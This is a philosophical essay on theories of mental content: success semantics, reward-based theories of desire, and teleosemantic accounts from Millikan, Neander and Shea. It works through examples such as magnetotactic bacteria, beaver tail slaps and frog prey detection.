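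False beliefs sometimes lead to success by luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, which has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. Water somewhere along the path was enough for this walk to succeed, but that isn't what the monkey believes, because the same belief would also prompt other journeys. If the monkey had set off for the stream from the far side of the valley, it would have missed the pool.

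### The locked door

The farmer won't get any food by acting on B if the farmer also believes that the fridge is in the cellar, when it is in the kitchen. Blackburn objected that the truth of one belief can't guarantee success, because the agent may have any number of false beliefs about other things. The usual reply, which Nanay compares to solving simultaneous equations, is that each belief contributes to many actions. B helps the farmer to find lunch, feed a guest and keep the dog out of the leftovers, combined with different beliefs each time. Its content is the condition that guarantees success in all these cases when the other beliefs are true.

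But even if all the farmer's beliefs are true, the action may fail because a child has locked the fridge. Whyte replied that we act partly on a belief that nothing will get in our way, and that this belief is false if the door is locked. Nanay argues that this reply fails however we understand the extra belief. If it is a belief we need in order to be motivated, it is stronger than necessary. We need only lack the belief that there is an obstacle, and we often try things that we expect may fail. If it is defined as whatever would guarantee success when added to our other beliefs, the guarantee is trivial, because it would hold just as well if B were about ink in the fridge.

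Nanay therefore limits the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide our movements. He argues that these aren't beliefs. If you practise throwing a basketball in goggles that shift everything to the left, you will miss at first when you take them off, and then improve, though your beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout. Nanay also replaces the guarantee with a probability:

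P(success | representation correct) > P(success | representation incorrect)

This has to hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. You are more likely to grasp an apple if you represent its position, size and weight correctly, but you could still fail, for example if it exploded when you touched it.

*Still Unsuccessful* (2018) argues that unforeseen obstacles defeat this version too. One difficulty is that too many conditions raise the probability of success. You are more likely to grasp the apple if it isn't about to explode and there is no pane of glass in front of it, but the state that guides your hand surely doesn't represent either condition. The theory also no longer covers concepts like COW. Nanay accepts that the same pragmatic representation guides a slap aimed at Archibald Leach and a slap aimed at Cary Grant, who were the same man, because it represents where the face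 is and not whose it is.

Uncertain beliefs cause another problem. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Ida is 50% confident of a claim and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if the claim is false. Her action succeeds if the claim is false, so the theory seems to give her belief the opposite of its real content. Defenders reply that the belief has the content it would have if she were certain, but the paper criticises this reply.

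### Food or light

Opening the fridge also turns on a light. If we say that the farmer wanted light, then B was the belief that there is a light in the fridge. This explains equally well why the farmer opened the door. The farmer then eats, which seems to support the view that the farmer wanted food, but perhaps the farmer also wants empty plates and believes that eating will empty them. We can often protect a strange account of someone's beliefs by adopting an equally strange account of their desires.

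Success semantics therefore needs an account of desire that doesn't rely on the content of beliefs. It would be circular to say that a desire is for whatever our actions would bring about if our beliefs were true. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire is for whatever would end the restless activity it causes. Wittgenstein objected that, on this view, if a punch in the stomach took away his appetite for an apple, the punch would be what he had wanted.

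### What was the desire selected for?

Papineau starts with desires and says a desire is for the effect it was selected to produce. Thirst is for water because our ancestors' thirst led them to get water, which helped them survive. The content of a belief then depends on the desire. If a desire has the function of producing E, and a belief makes us pursue E by doing A, the belief's truth condition is whatever ensures that A leads to E.

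Getting water also led to survival and children, so we might ask why those aren't the function of thirst. Papineau replies that each part of an organism has a *specific* function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have within the larger system. Thirst has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails in its own function of absorbing it.

This test may exclude too much. If the farmer drinks vinegar from an unmarked glass, the farmer's thirst isn't at fault either, since the mistake was in the belief about the glass. By the same reasoning, the function of thirst might be only to make us drink.

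Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, suggests a way to avoid this. Ward argues that a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on any particular behaviour. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger. Thirst can lead the farmer to turn on a tap, walk to a well or ask a neighbour for a glass, so it can't represent any one of these movements. This gives Papineau a reason not to choose an effect too early in the chain as the content. But all these routes to water also lead to relief and survival, so Ward's condition doesn't determine which of the later effects is the content.

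Papineau's theory also has to explain new desires. Papineau admits that no gene spread because it made people want an iPhone. But he points out that a chameleon on a branch may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism for matching whatever was in the background. Similarly, selection may have favoured a system that builds new thoughts from old concepts. Those concepts may get their functions from learning, or from ways of thinking that children pick up from their parents.

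The same answer helps with desires that can't bring about their own satisfaction. Wishing for rain has never caused rain, so the wish can't have been selected for doing so. But the farmer's *beliefs* about rain help keep the hay dry, and this may give RAIN a content that the farmer can then use in a wish.

I think this reply works for rain. But we began by using desires to explain what beliefs are about, and now some desires get their content from concepts that appear in beliefs. This is not circular if a few basic desires, such as those for food and water, come first. It is much less clear how we could get from those to a desire to prove a theorem.

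### Wanting as a kind of learning

Dretske held that a basic desire is a desire for whatever it makes reinforcing. A rat will repeat what it did just before it got water if it is thirsty, but not if it has drunk its fill. On this account, thirst is a desire for water because it is the state in which getting water strengthens the behaviour that led to it. We can describe this effect without mentioning what the rat believes.

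Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed a related view, the reward theory of desire. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that, on this view, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, which is anything that sets off a certain kind of learning. The desire consists in having a reward system organised so that representing the desired thing as happening would help to produce a learning signal, so someone can have the desire even while asleep.

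The reward theory distinguishes wanting something from tending to pursue it, unlike many theories of desire. In a well-known example from Warren Quinn, a man turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He doesn't seem to want the radios to be on, which fits the reward theory as long as turning them on isn't a reward for him. On this theory, the farmer can also want rain without being able to do anything about it, since good news can be a reward even if we did nothing to earn it.

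### One update

The learning signal in this theory is a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In a standard model, V(s) is the total reward the animal expects from a situation s onwards. If it receives a reward r and moves into a new situation s′, the error δ is:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The animal then adds a fraction of this error to its old estimate, V(s).

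De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, which counts as a reward of 1. Suppose the mouse had expected 0.4 after the sound and expects nothing more after the cheese. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the mouse corrects half of each error, its estimate rises by 0.3 to 0.7. If no cheese follows the next sound, the error will be −0.7 and the estimate will fall to 0.35.

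The term V(s′) lets the mouse learn before any reward arrives. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas compares this to a weather forecast. If on Monday you think there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday you think the chance is only 60%, you can conclude before Saturday that Monday's forecast was too high.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that some neurons that release the chemical dopamine in monkeys' brains behave much like δ. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes how these neurons fired more when the monkeys got unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, they fired less than usual. Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine neurons differ from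 one another, and a single number seems too simple to capture everything they do.

Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong part of this system. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the idea of eating frog legs, tries them to please a host and loves them. If wanting something depends on how our reward system would respond to getting it, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along. Pober says wanting depends on the *expected* reward, so she began to want them only after trying them. This seems right about Marge, although Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that what she had always wanted was tasty food.

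Neither version gives success semantics an account of desire that doesn't already rely on representation. The reward system responds to representations of food or of a dance partner's smile, so the reward theory can explain which of the things we represent we also want, but not what those representations are about. If we explain the farmer's belief about the fridge by a desire for food, and explain the desire by a representation of food, we still have to explain what makes that representation about food. A causal theory might do so, but then the explanation of content would no longer start with desire. Dretske's account avoids this problem, because water can strengthen a rat's behaviour whether or not the rat represents it.

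### What is the error signal about?

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea argues that these signals represent the content of other representations. He thinks the error signal is like the remark that the price on a tag is higher than last week, which is about the tag's content, rather than the remark that the tag is printed in blue. In the mouse, a signal of 0.6 would mean that the cheese was worth 0.6 more than the mouse's estimate, and would also be an instruction to raise the estimate. If an electrode produced the same signal when the estimate was accurate, the signal would be false.

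The error signal differs from a thermostat, which also responds to the difference between two quantities but doesn't represent the content of anything. A thermostat changes the room to fit its setting, whereas the error signal changes the estimate to fit the reward. This makes it more plausible that the signal is about the estimate. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, agrees that prediction errors are about something but denies that they are representations. Figdor calls them evaluations, which help a system to adjust and have their own standards of success.

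If Shea is right, the mouse has a state about its own expectations, even though it has no concept of an expectation. But Shea assumes that the estimate already represents how much reward will come, so the argument doesn't explain how the estimate got that content. It also doesn't connect the estimate with cheese in particular, since anything else worth 1 to the mouse would have produced the same error.

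### Food, pleasure and children

When we eat, we usually get both food and the pleasure of eating, so hunger might be a desire for either. Dretske's account seems to favour pleasure, because rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no food value. But a pleasant taste isn't always the source of the reward. Carruthers notes in *Pleasure and Desire* that sugar and fat in the gut send reward signals to the brain without our being aware of them, and he counts these signals as unconscious pleasures.

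Carruthers himself thinks that to want something is to represent it with pleasure built in. When the farmer imagines dinner, the brain responds with some pleasure, which becomes part of how the farmer represents the meal. The farmer still wants the meal rather than the pleasure, just as "dinner" written in large letters is still a word for a meal rather than for size. Carruthers also thinks that pleasure carries information about what is good for us in evolutionary terms, so desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. This view explains how a desire can involve pleasure and still be for food, but not why the imagined meal represents food.

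Papineau can say that hunger is for food because pleasure without food wouldn't have kept our ancestors alive. But pleasure probably also helped them survive by teaching them what to eat next time. To conclude that hunger is for food, Papineau has to treat this teaching as the function of pleasure, not of hunger. That seems reasonable but needs its own argument.

Sex and offspring are easier to separate as objects of desire. Children arrive about nine months after sex, too late to reinforce the behaviour that produced them, so Dretske's account implies that the desire is for sex. Papineau reaches the same answer through specific functions, since the desire performs its specific function by leading to sex, even if no pregnancy follows. Success semantics also requires this answer. Suppose a couple want sex but don't want a child, and use a contraceptive because they believe it works. If it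 does, they satisfy both desires. If their desire for sex were a desire for offspring, the two desires would conflict, and no belief about contraceptives could help them satisfy both.

### The cheese or the signal

Perhaps the mouse really wants the reward signal that cheese produces. In the model, anything that produced the same signal would be just as good as cheese. De Font-Reaulx points out that if we are trying to maximise the signal, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it, which researchers call wireheading. We usually see milder versions, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as something going wrong.

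One alternative is that reward consists in achieving our goals, including sophisticated ones we have learned. But then we must explain how we learned those goals, and if learning requires a goal to aim at, we face a regress. De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that the signal is *evidence* of how valuable something is. We use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, though our judgement is about the tree and not the retina. Similarly, the mouse uses the reward signal to estimate the value of the cheese. Pressing the button would only give us misleading evidence, like an optical illusion we had set up for ourselves.

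This explains how the signal and its object can differ, but not what determines the object. De Font-Reaulx mentions a learner for whom healthy eating matters but whose signal responds to sugar, so it never arrives at the right values. We could equally say that sugar is what matters to this learner and that its values are accurate. De Font-Reaulx defines value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates how strongly we are motivated, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. Both descriptions of the learner fit that role. To say that the learner is wrong about healthy eating, we need a further fact that makes healthy eating, and not sugar, what it was trying to track.

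## How could a biological function give a mental state its content?

A learner that pursues sugar has made a mistake only if something determines that it was supposed to track healthy eating. Teleosemantic theories try to derive this standard from the functions that states have because of past selection. Suppose a state of a farmer's brain has the function of occurring when a cow is present. If a horse triggers it, the state fails to perform its function, and we can identify that failure without first saying what the state means.

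### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping is its function, and most teleosemanticists think that history explains why. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise did nothing to help. The philosopher Karen Neander gave a definition of this sort in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Slightly simplified, a part X of an organism has the function of doing Z if:

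1. earlier parts of the same type did Z, and this helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce; and
2. this help caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce X.

Neither condition requires X to do Z now, or even to be capable of it, so the definition allows for malfunction. Robert Cummins defended a different account, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to the workings of a larger system. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) point out in *Millikan and Her Critics* that a part always performs its function in Cummins's sense. A heart that had stopped would have lost the function of pumping. That may be good enough for some purposes in biology, but a theory of content built on it would not allow for misrepresentation.

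A part can also fail to perform its function when nothing is wrong with it. A healthy heart can't circulate blood in an animal that has lost too much blood. Likewise, the farmer's eyes and brain may be healthy on the evening when a horse triggers the concept COW, and the resulting mental state may still fail to perform its function.

Teleosemanticists regard statements about functions as descriptions of past events, so saying that a heart has a function does not imply that it has obligations. A trait can also lose a function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, so some versions of the definition count only recent selection.

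### What counts as selection?

Natural selection can't have favoured any part of the farmer's brain for responding to tractors. If functions explain the content of TRACTOR, some of them must come from quicker processes. Dretske counted conditioning as one such process, and it gave the rat's brain state its function. Ruth Millikan's teleosemantic theory also includes cultural selection, in which people copy some words and practices more than others because of their effects. Justin Garson added selection among connections in the brain.

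A definition of function can easily count too many effects as functions. In 1976 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. But suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is holding on, and he is still holding on because it flows, so on Wright's proposal the function of his grip is to let the current through. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Wright later conceded the problem and required the effect to be beneficial.

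In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau describe a rat that enters a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons fires at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it eats something red and nothing when it tries something blue. If the red neuron's connection survives for this reason and the blue neuron's disappears, then the surviving connection has acquired the function of making the rat eat, even if none of the rat's ancestors ever met these red things. They think real brains may work somewhat like this, because dopamine seems to strengthen connections that were active when an unexpected reward arrived.

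Justine Kingsbury objected that selection involves reproduction, whereas a connection between neurons merely lasts or doesn't. Hard pebbles on a beach last longer than soft ones, but surely hardness isn't their function. Garson and Papineau answer that connections in the brain compete with each other, whereas the rate at which one pebble wears away makes no difference to the rest. They add that neural selection can build on its own results, as when the winning nerve fibres in a zebrafish go on to form new connections. The first answer seems better, because they allow that a function may not need this kind of building, and that a single round of selection, such as the spread of dark moths in sooty Manchester, may be enough. The first answer would also deal with the man on the pole, since his grip isn't competing with anything.

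If this is right, a brain state can acquire a function within a lifetime, but we still have to say which function it acquires. The rat's connection survived because it responded to red things and because those things were edible, so the state could be about red things or about food.

### Bacteria that follow magnets

Dretske raised this difficulty in 1986 with a much simpler organism. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, and Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that swimming along them takes the bacteria towards the mud. Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere swim towards magnetic north and those in the Southern Hemisphere swim south, because those directions lead down. Dretske's bacteria can't live in water with much oxygen, and the sediment at the bottom has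 very little.

If someone holds a bar magnet near these bacteria, they may follow it upwards and die. The magnetosomes seem to have misrepresented where the safe water is. But we could also say that their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did perfectly. The choice between these contents also determines whether northern bacteria make a mistake when we move them to the Southern Hemisphere, where swimming north takes them up.

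| What the magnetosomes represent | A bar magnet leads the bacteria up | Northern bacteria go south of the equator |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of the local magnetic field | Correct | Correct |
| The direction of the Earth's magnetic north | Mistaken | Correct |
| The direction of water with less oxygen | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The bacteria's evolutionary history doesn't obviously favour any row. Selection favoured bacteria that got away from oxygen by following the local field. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. The problem is to explain how a state can be about a distal feature, which is further from the organism, such as the oxygen-poor water, and not about the nearer, proximal feature by which the organism detects it. The same problem arose earlier with the suggestion that COW might be about a pattern on the farmer's retina.

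Giving the bacteria a second sense wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose they could also find the bottom by swimming away from light. Their inner state might then be about oxygen, but it might equally be about *magnetic north or less light*.

### Learning new ways to detect the same thing

Dretske concluded that an organism can have a definite distal content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same feature. The farmer may at first recognise cows by sight, then learn to recognise them by their hoofprints, and eventually by a dot on a phone that shows a collar's position. Dretske therefore thought, much as Fodor did about retinal patterns, that COW had no fixed list of proximal features to be about. His bacteria can't learn, so their magnetosomes have no definite content and the bar magnet doesn't clearly cause an error.

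Barry Loewer replied in 1987 that conditioning ends at death. When the farmer dies, the list of stimuli is complete, and COW could have had the function of indicating whatever is on it. If functions come from past selection, the same point holds at any moment in the farmer's life, because only a limited number of stimuli have contributed to that selection so far, and future lessons can't have affected it.

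Loewer mentioned that Dretske might appeal to ways of detecting cows that the farmer *could* have learned, but wasn't sure this would work. One problem is that the farmer could also have learned to apply the same mental item to horses. To exclude those lessons, we would have to count only the possible lessons that preserve the concept's content, but that content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

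The learning requirement also seems too strict. If learning is necessary for definite content, an animal's inborn senses can't misrepresent anything. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning isn't enough to make misrepresentation possible either. By 1988 Dretske seems to have stopped requiring learning for all content and required it only for content that explains behaviour, such as the rat's bar-pressing. This left him without an explanation of how inborn perception can be about distant things.

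### Millikan and the users of a signal

Millikan looks instead at what happens after a representation occurs. On her theory, which she calls biosemantics, a representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and one or more *consumers*, which respond to it. Evolution or learning has shaped them to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Within a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a system that controls movement.

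To find out what a signal represents, we first ask what the consumer's response is for. When a beaver dives at the sound of a slap, the dive is for escaping danger. We then consider the past occasions on which diving let beavers escape danger and so helped to keep them diving at slaps. Finally, we ask what the slap had to correspond to on those occasions for diving to succeed in the usual way. Diving helped because there was danger at the time and place of the slap, so the slap represents danger at that time and place.

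Millikan calls such conditions Normal, with a capital letter, because they needn't be common. Suppose that only ten beaver tail slaps in a hundred warn of a real threat. Diving at the other ninety wastes energy, but the ten could still explain why beavers dive, and the slap would still be about danger. On Dretske's strict notion of indication, such an unreliable slap could not indicate danger.

The beavers also needed oxygen to get away, but the slap isn't about oxygen. Ryder and colleagues explain this with what Millikan calls a mapping rule. A slap at a different time or place corresponds to danger at a different time or place, whereas oxygen is there whether or not a beaver slaps. The honeybee's waggle dance has a richer rule. A bee that has found nectar runs in a line while waggling, and the length and direction of the run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. The same rule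 determines the content of a dance that no bee has performed before.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that correspondence alone is too easy to come by. There are six ways to pair three dances with three patches of flowers, and more than three million ways to pair ten with ten. One pairing stands out because the watching bees' successful flights depended on it. A small version of Kripke's problem also returns when a dance is for a patch further away than any bee has yet flown, because earlier flights fit several rules that give different distances for that dance. Millikan could presumably answer that selection favoured a mechanism that converts the length of any run in the dance into a distance in the same way.

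For the bacteria, the signal is the pull of the magnetosomes and the consumer is whatever makes the bacterium swim. Swimming helped their ancestors when the pull was towards water with less oxygen. Going towards magnetic north didn't help them in itself, so on Millikan's theory the pull represents the direction of less oxygen, as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* also conclude. The bar magnet and the journey south therefore both lead to mistakes, though the magnetosomes work as they always have. By the same reasoning, the farmer's concept doesn't represent patterns of light on the retina, because those patterns don't provide milk.

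The facts about a real organism's past may be hard to get. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) described a bacterium from New England, nicknamed the barbell, that swims south in response to high oxygen. In the northern hemisphere this should take it up rather than down. On Millikan's theory, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it is making a mistake. Swimming south may have done something else for its ancestors, in which case the pull of its magnets represents that.

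Many philosophers worry that this makes content too independent of what an organism can detect. Oxygen has no effect on the bacterium's magnets, which lead to the right place only because the magnetic field happens to slope towards the mud. Peter Godfrey-Smith observed that, on Millikan's theory, a state can be about a condition no matter how poorly the state's producer can track that condition. Millikan replied that this is often what we want. Dark clouds make a farmer think that it is going to rain, and the rain can't affect the thought because it hasn't fallen yet. This is a good reply, although the farmer can at least find out later whether it rained.

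### Neander and the causes of perception

Neander thought that to explain the content of perceptual states, we should look at how they arise. Some parts of the body have the function of responding to one thing by doing another, which Neander called a *response function*. The pineal gland, for instance, has the function of releasing melatonin when the light dims. Similarly, a visual system may have the function of going into a certain state, RED, in response to red things. On this theory, RED represents red because red things are what the system is supposed to respond to by going into that state. Responding to something requires being affected by it, so selection can't have favoured a system for responding to something that never affected it.

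This doesn't yet solve the problem of distal content. A ripe berry causes RED by way of light on the retina, so selection also favoured the visual system for responding to the light. Neander therefore added a second clause. A sensory state R represents C, and not some more proximal P, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

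RED is about the colour of the berry, because responding to the light was useful as a way of responding to the berry, and not the other way round.

Neander offered the theory for perceptual systems, which a bacterium may not have, but applying it anyway gives a different answer from Millikan's. Oxygen doesn't move the magnetosomes, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. This leaves the local magnetic field and the Earth's field, which normally produces it. The second clause seems to select the Earth's field, since following the local field helped the bacteria only when it led them along the Earth's. The bar magnet would then cause a mistake, but the journey to the Southern Hemisphere would not. The bacteria there would correctly represent the direction of magnetic north, even though following it would kill them.

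Neander could reasonably say that the organism perceives one thing correctly but uses what it perceives in a way that no longer suits its surroundings. We would say something similar about a sailor who reads a compass correctly but has the wrong chart. Whether this is the better description matters more for animals with eyes, such as frogs.

The second clause has caused much of the trouble for the theory. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether it is consistent with Neander's basic idea. One way to put the worry is that the first clause depends on what affects the system, while the second depends on why being affected was useful. If usefulness matters, we might ask why the content should stop at the berry and not extend to its food value. Neander's answer is that food value doesn't cause RED. Peter Schulte thinks the clause is consistent but gives the wrong contents in some cases,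 perhaps including smell, and has developed a revised version. Garson and Papineau take the difficulty as a reason to prefer theories like Millikan's, which don't face it.

The requirement that a perceptual state be caused by what it represents may also be too strong. Todd Ganson points out that we judge how far away things are partly from visual cues that tend to accompany a certain distance without being effects of it. If he is right, Neander's theory can't explain how perception represents distance on the basis of those cues.

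Another of Millikan's objections concerns beliefs that are true by luck. Someone might conclude from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he might happen to be there. The belief didn't arise in the proper way, but it serves its consumers as well as any other true belief. Millikan inferred that selection favours producers for making *true* representations, not for making them in response to the right causes. But Neander's theory can allow for lucky truths. If an electrode produces RED while a red berry happens to be in view, RED still represents red, and there is something red there. Millikan's example shows that the way a particular state arose doesn't settle whether it is true, and Neander can accept that.

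### Shea's combination

Shea's theory uses both the outcomes that representations help to produce and the information they carry. He begins with what he calls *task functions*. In the main case, an outcome is a task function of a system if it is robust and stabilised.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, that outcome is not robust, but it becomes minimally robust if a change in the light also makes them close. An outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system still does so. This can happen in three ways: through natural selection, through the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual organism alive, or through learning with feedback, in which an organism repeats what went well.

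The second ingredient is an *exploitable relation* between something inside the system and something outside it. This is often a correlation, where one condition makes another more or less likely. It can also be a resemblance in structure, as when the relations between points on a map match the relations between places. A state usually correlates with many things, and according to Shea, it gets its content from the correlation that directly explains how the system performs its task function.

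Suppose somebody practises catching a ball until they can do it from most directions and in most weather. Catching the ball is now a robust outcome that feedback from past attempts has stabilised, even if the catcher's ancestors never saw a ball. The mental state that guides the hand correlates with both the ball's position and the pattern of light on the retina. It is about the position because the position directly explains why the hand ends up around the ball, while the pattern helps to explain this only because it correlates with the position.

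It isn't obvious that Dretske's bacteria have any task functions. If only the magnetic field affected where they swam, they would resemble the plant that responds only to temperature. But according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, scientists had long seen real magnetic bacteria swim north in response to high levels of oxygen, so they seem to respond to two kinds of input. That may be enough for minimal robustness. If it is, Shea's theory gives the same content as Millikan's, because the correlation with less oxygen directly explains how the bacteria survive, while the correlation with magnetic north explains it only through the correlation with oxygen.

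Tyler Burge thinks a theory has gone wrong if it finds representations in bacteria at all. We can explain why the bacteria swim down by describing their internal magnets, the magnetic field and how they swim, and it is hard to see what we gain by adding that the magnets represent something. Shea replies that this description leaves out why the behaviour succeeds. Schulte accepts more of Burge's complaint. He suggests that perceptual representation requires constancy, which a simple magnet lacks. Constancy is the ability to detect the same feature through changing stimuli, as when we see a sheet of paper as white in both sun and shade.

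Constancy also seems to help with distal content, because a system that responds the same way to a sheet of paper as the light changes is tracking the paper and not the light. Some philosophers doubt that constancy is enough. Lance Balthazar, in a forthcoming article listed on PhilArchive, uses colour constancy to challenge Schulte's account.

### How to have a concept of something new

Neander's theory concerns perception, and Shea sets beliefs, desires and conscious states aside as harder cases. Millikan's theory is supposed to cover all our concepts, including those of things that never affected our ancestors. It relies on two kinds of function, which Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, distinguishes roughly as follows:

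- An item has a *direct* function if it is a copy of earlier items, and it exists because they had a certain effect.
- An item has a *derived* function if a device with a certain function produced it as a means of performing that function in the circumstances.

The chameleon's new shade of brown has a derived function. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives another example, a screwdriver in use. Its user intends to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood, and the screwdriver inherits this function even though nobody has done exactly that before. A theory of content can't start with the user's intention, but an inborn learning mechanism could play the same role without having intentions.

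Millikan supposes that selection gave us mechanisms for learning to recognise things such as faces and animal species. When the farmer encountered cows as a child, one of these mechanisms produced the concept COW. COW therefore has the derived function of recognising cows, even if none of the farmer's ancestors ever met one. The farmer's beliefs about cows don't determine what the concept is true of, so someone who thinks cows have manes still has a concept of cows.

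This is an attractive account of concepts like COW. It is less informative about a child whose early lessons mixed two species that look alike, because the mechanism is supposed to settle on one species and it isn't clear which one it has settled on.

Derived functions may also explain some learning in which nothing rewards the learner's response. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell before food arrives, neurons that respond to the bell become connected to neurons that respond to food. Garson and Papineau note that the connection forms because the neurons fire together, whether or not it helps the dog. They say that the connection can still represent that food will follow the bell, because selection favoured the learning mechanism for recording whatever regularities the animal meets.

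### Unicorns and democracy

Unicorns have never existed, so none has helped anyone survive, and no child has learned what they look like by seeing one. The obvious suggestion, which Fodor also had to fall back on, is that we build UNICORN out of simpler concepts of real things. Millikan's mapping rules show how such combinations could work in a whole thought. Replacing COW with HORSE in *there is a cow in the top field* predictably changes which situation the thought corresponds to, even if no one has had the new thought before.

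The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two well-known difficulties for this strategy. One comes from Quine, who doubted that we can separate what a word means from what people merely believe. Having a horn on the forehead may seem to be part of the meaning of "unicorn", but in stories unicorns are also fierce and only a maiden can tame them. A defender of the theory has to say which of these ideas belong to the concept. The other difficulty comes from Kripke's work on ignorance and error. A child who thinks that unicorns have two horns seems to be wrong about unicorns, rather than right about some other creature. The combination may also not be sufficient. If a surgeon attached a horn to a horse's forehead, we probably wouldn't call the result a unicorn.

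Cultural selection doesn't easily explain the content of UNICORN. People have copied the word "unicorn" for centuries, partly because they enjoy the stories, but the success of those stories depended on facts about the audience. Millikan would need to show that the word already has its content when people use it in stories. The best explanation still seems to be that UNICORN gets its content from some combination of other concepts, but this depends on an account of how we combine concepts, which teleosemantics doesn't itself supply.

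DEMOCRACY is difficult for different reasons. Democracies exist and affect people's lives, but they have no characteristic look or smell, and they are too recent for natural selection to have favoured a way of detecting them. Christopher Peacocke argued that teleosemantics cannot in principle deal with some contents of this general sort. It may work for food, shelter and mates, but not for things that make no selective difference to our success. Quarks are the clearest case, because they are present whether or not a thought helps us, so their presence can't explain why some thoughts succeeded.

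We could try to build DEMOCRACY out of simpler concepts, such as VOTE and GOVERNMENT, though these aren't very simple either. We also have to account for error again. Someone who thinks that any country with a president is a democracy has a false belief about democracy, and our theory shouldn't count it as a true belief about countries with presidents. No one has shown that we have an inborn mechanism for learning to recognise forms of government, as we may have for animal species.

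Cultural selection looks more promising here than it did for unicorns. People might keep using "democracy" because it helps them predict how a country will treat its critics or replace its leaders, and it helps them only when it corresponds to actual democracies. But a dictator may also gain by calling their country democratic, and such uses help keep the word in circulation. A defender of Millikan could reply that the dictator's use works only because other people use the word honestly. This seems right, but using the word "honestly" means applying it to what one thinks is a democracy. To complete the explanation, we would have to describe the honest uses by what they do for people, without mentioning what anyone thinks.

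The encyclopedia is right that no naturalistic theory yet explains how we think about democracy, or even carburettors. A carburettor at least has a shape and a place in an engine, so an apprentice could learn to recognise one much as a child learns to recognise cows.

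## Does the frog represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing?

When a fly passes a hungry frog, a state of the frog's brain makes it snap at the fly. Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about whether this state represents flies, food or small dark moving things.

### What makes a frog snap

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) report in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will leap at almost any object the size of an insect or a worm, as long as the object moves like one.

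To find out what the eye passes on to the brain, the experimenters held leopard frogs still and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. Each frog faced the inside of a grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, and they used magnets to move small objects over its surface. They found four main groups of fibres. One responded to sharp edges, another to small dark objects with convex outlines, another to moving edges and another to dimming light.

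The fibres that responded to small convex objects come closest to being fly detectors. Such a fibre responded when a dark square entered its part of the scene with a corner first, but not with a straight side first. The experimenters also used a colour photograph of flowers and grass. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. It didn't respond when they waved the photograph about on its own, or when they fixed the object to it and moved both together.

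These frogs couldn't snap at anything, so the experiment doesn't show what releases the snap. Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues studied this in toads from the early 1960s, and Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises the results. They moved black shapes in a circle around a toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. A stripe attracted the toad when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moved broadside on. A large enough stripe moving broadside on could signal a threat. Toads can make this distinction as soon as they stop being tadpoles, before they have caught any prey.

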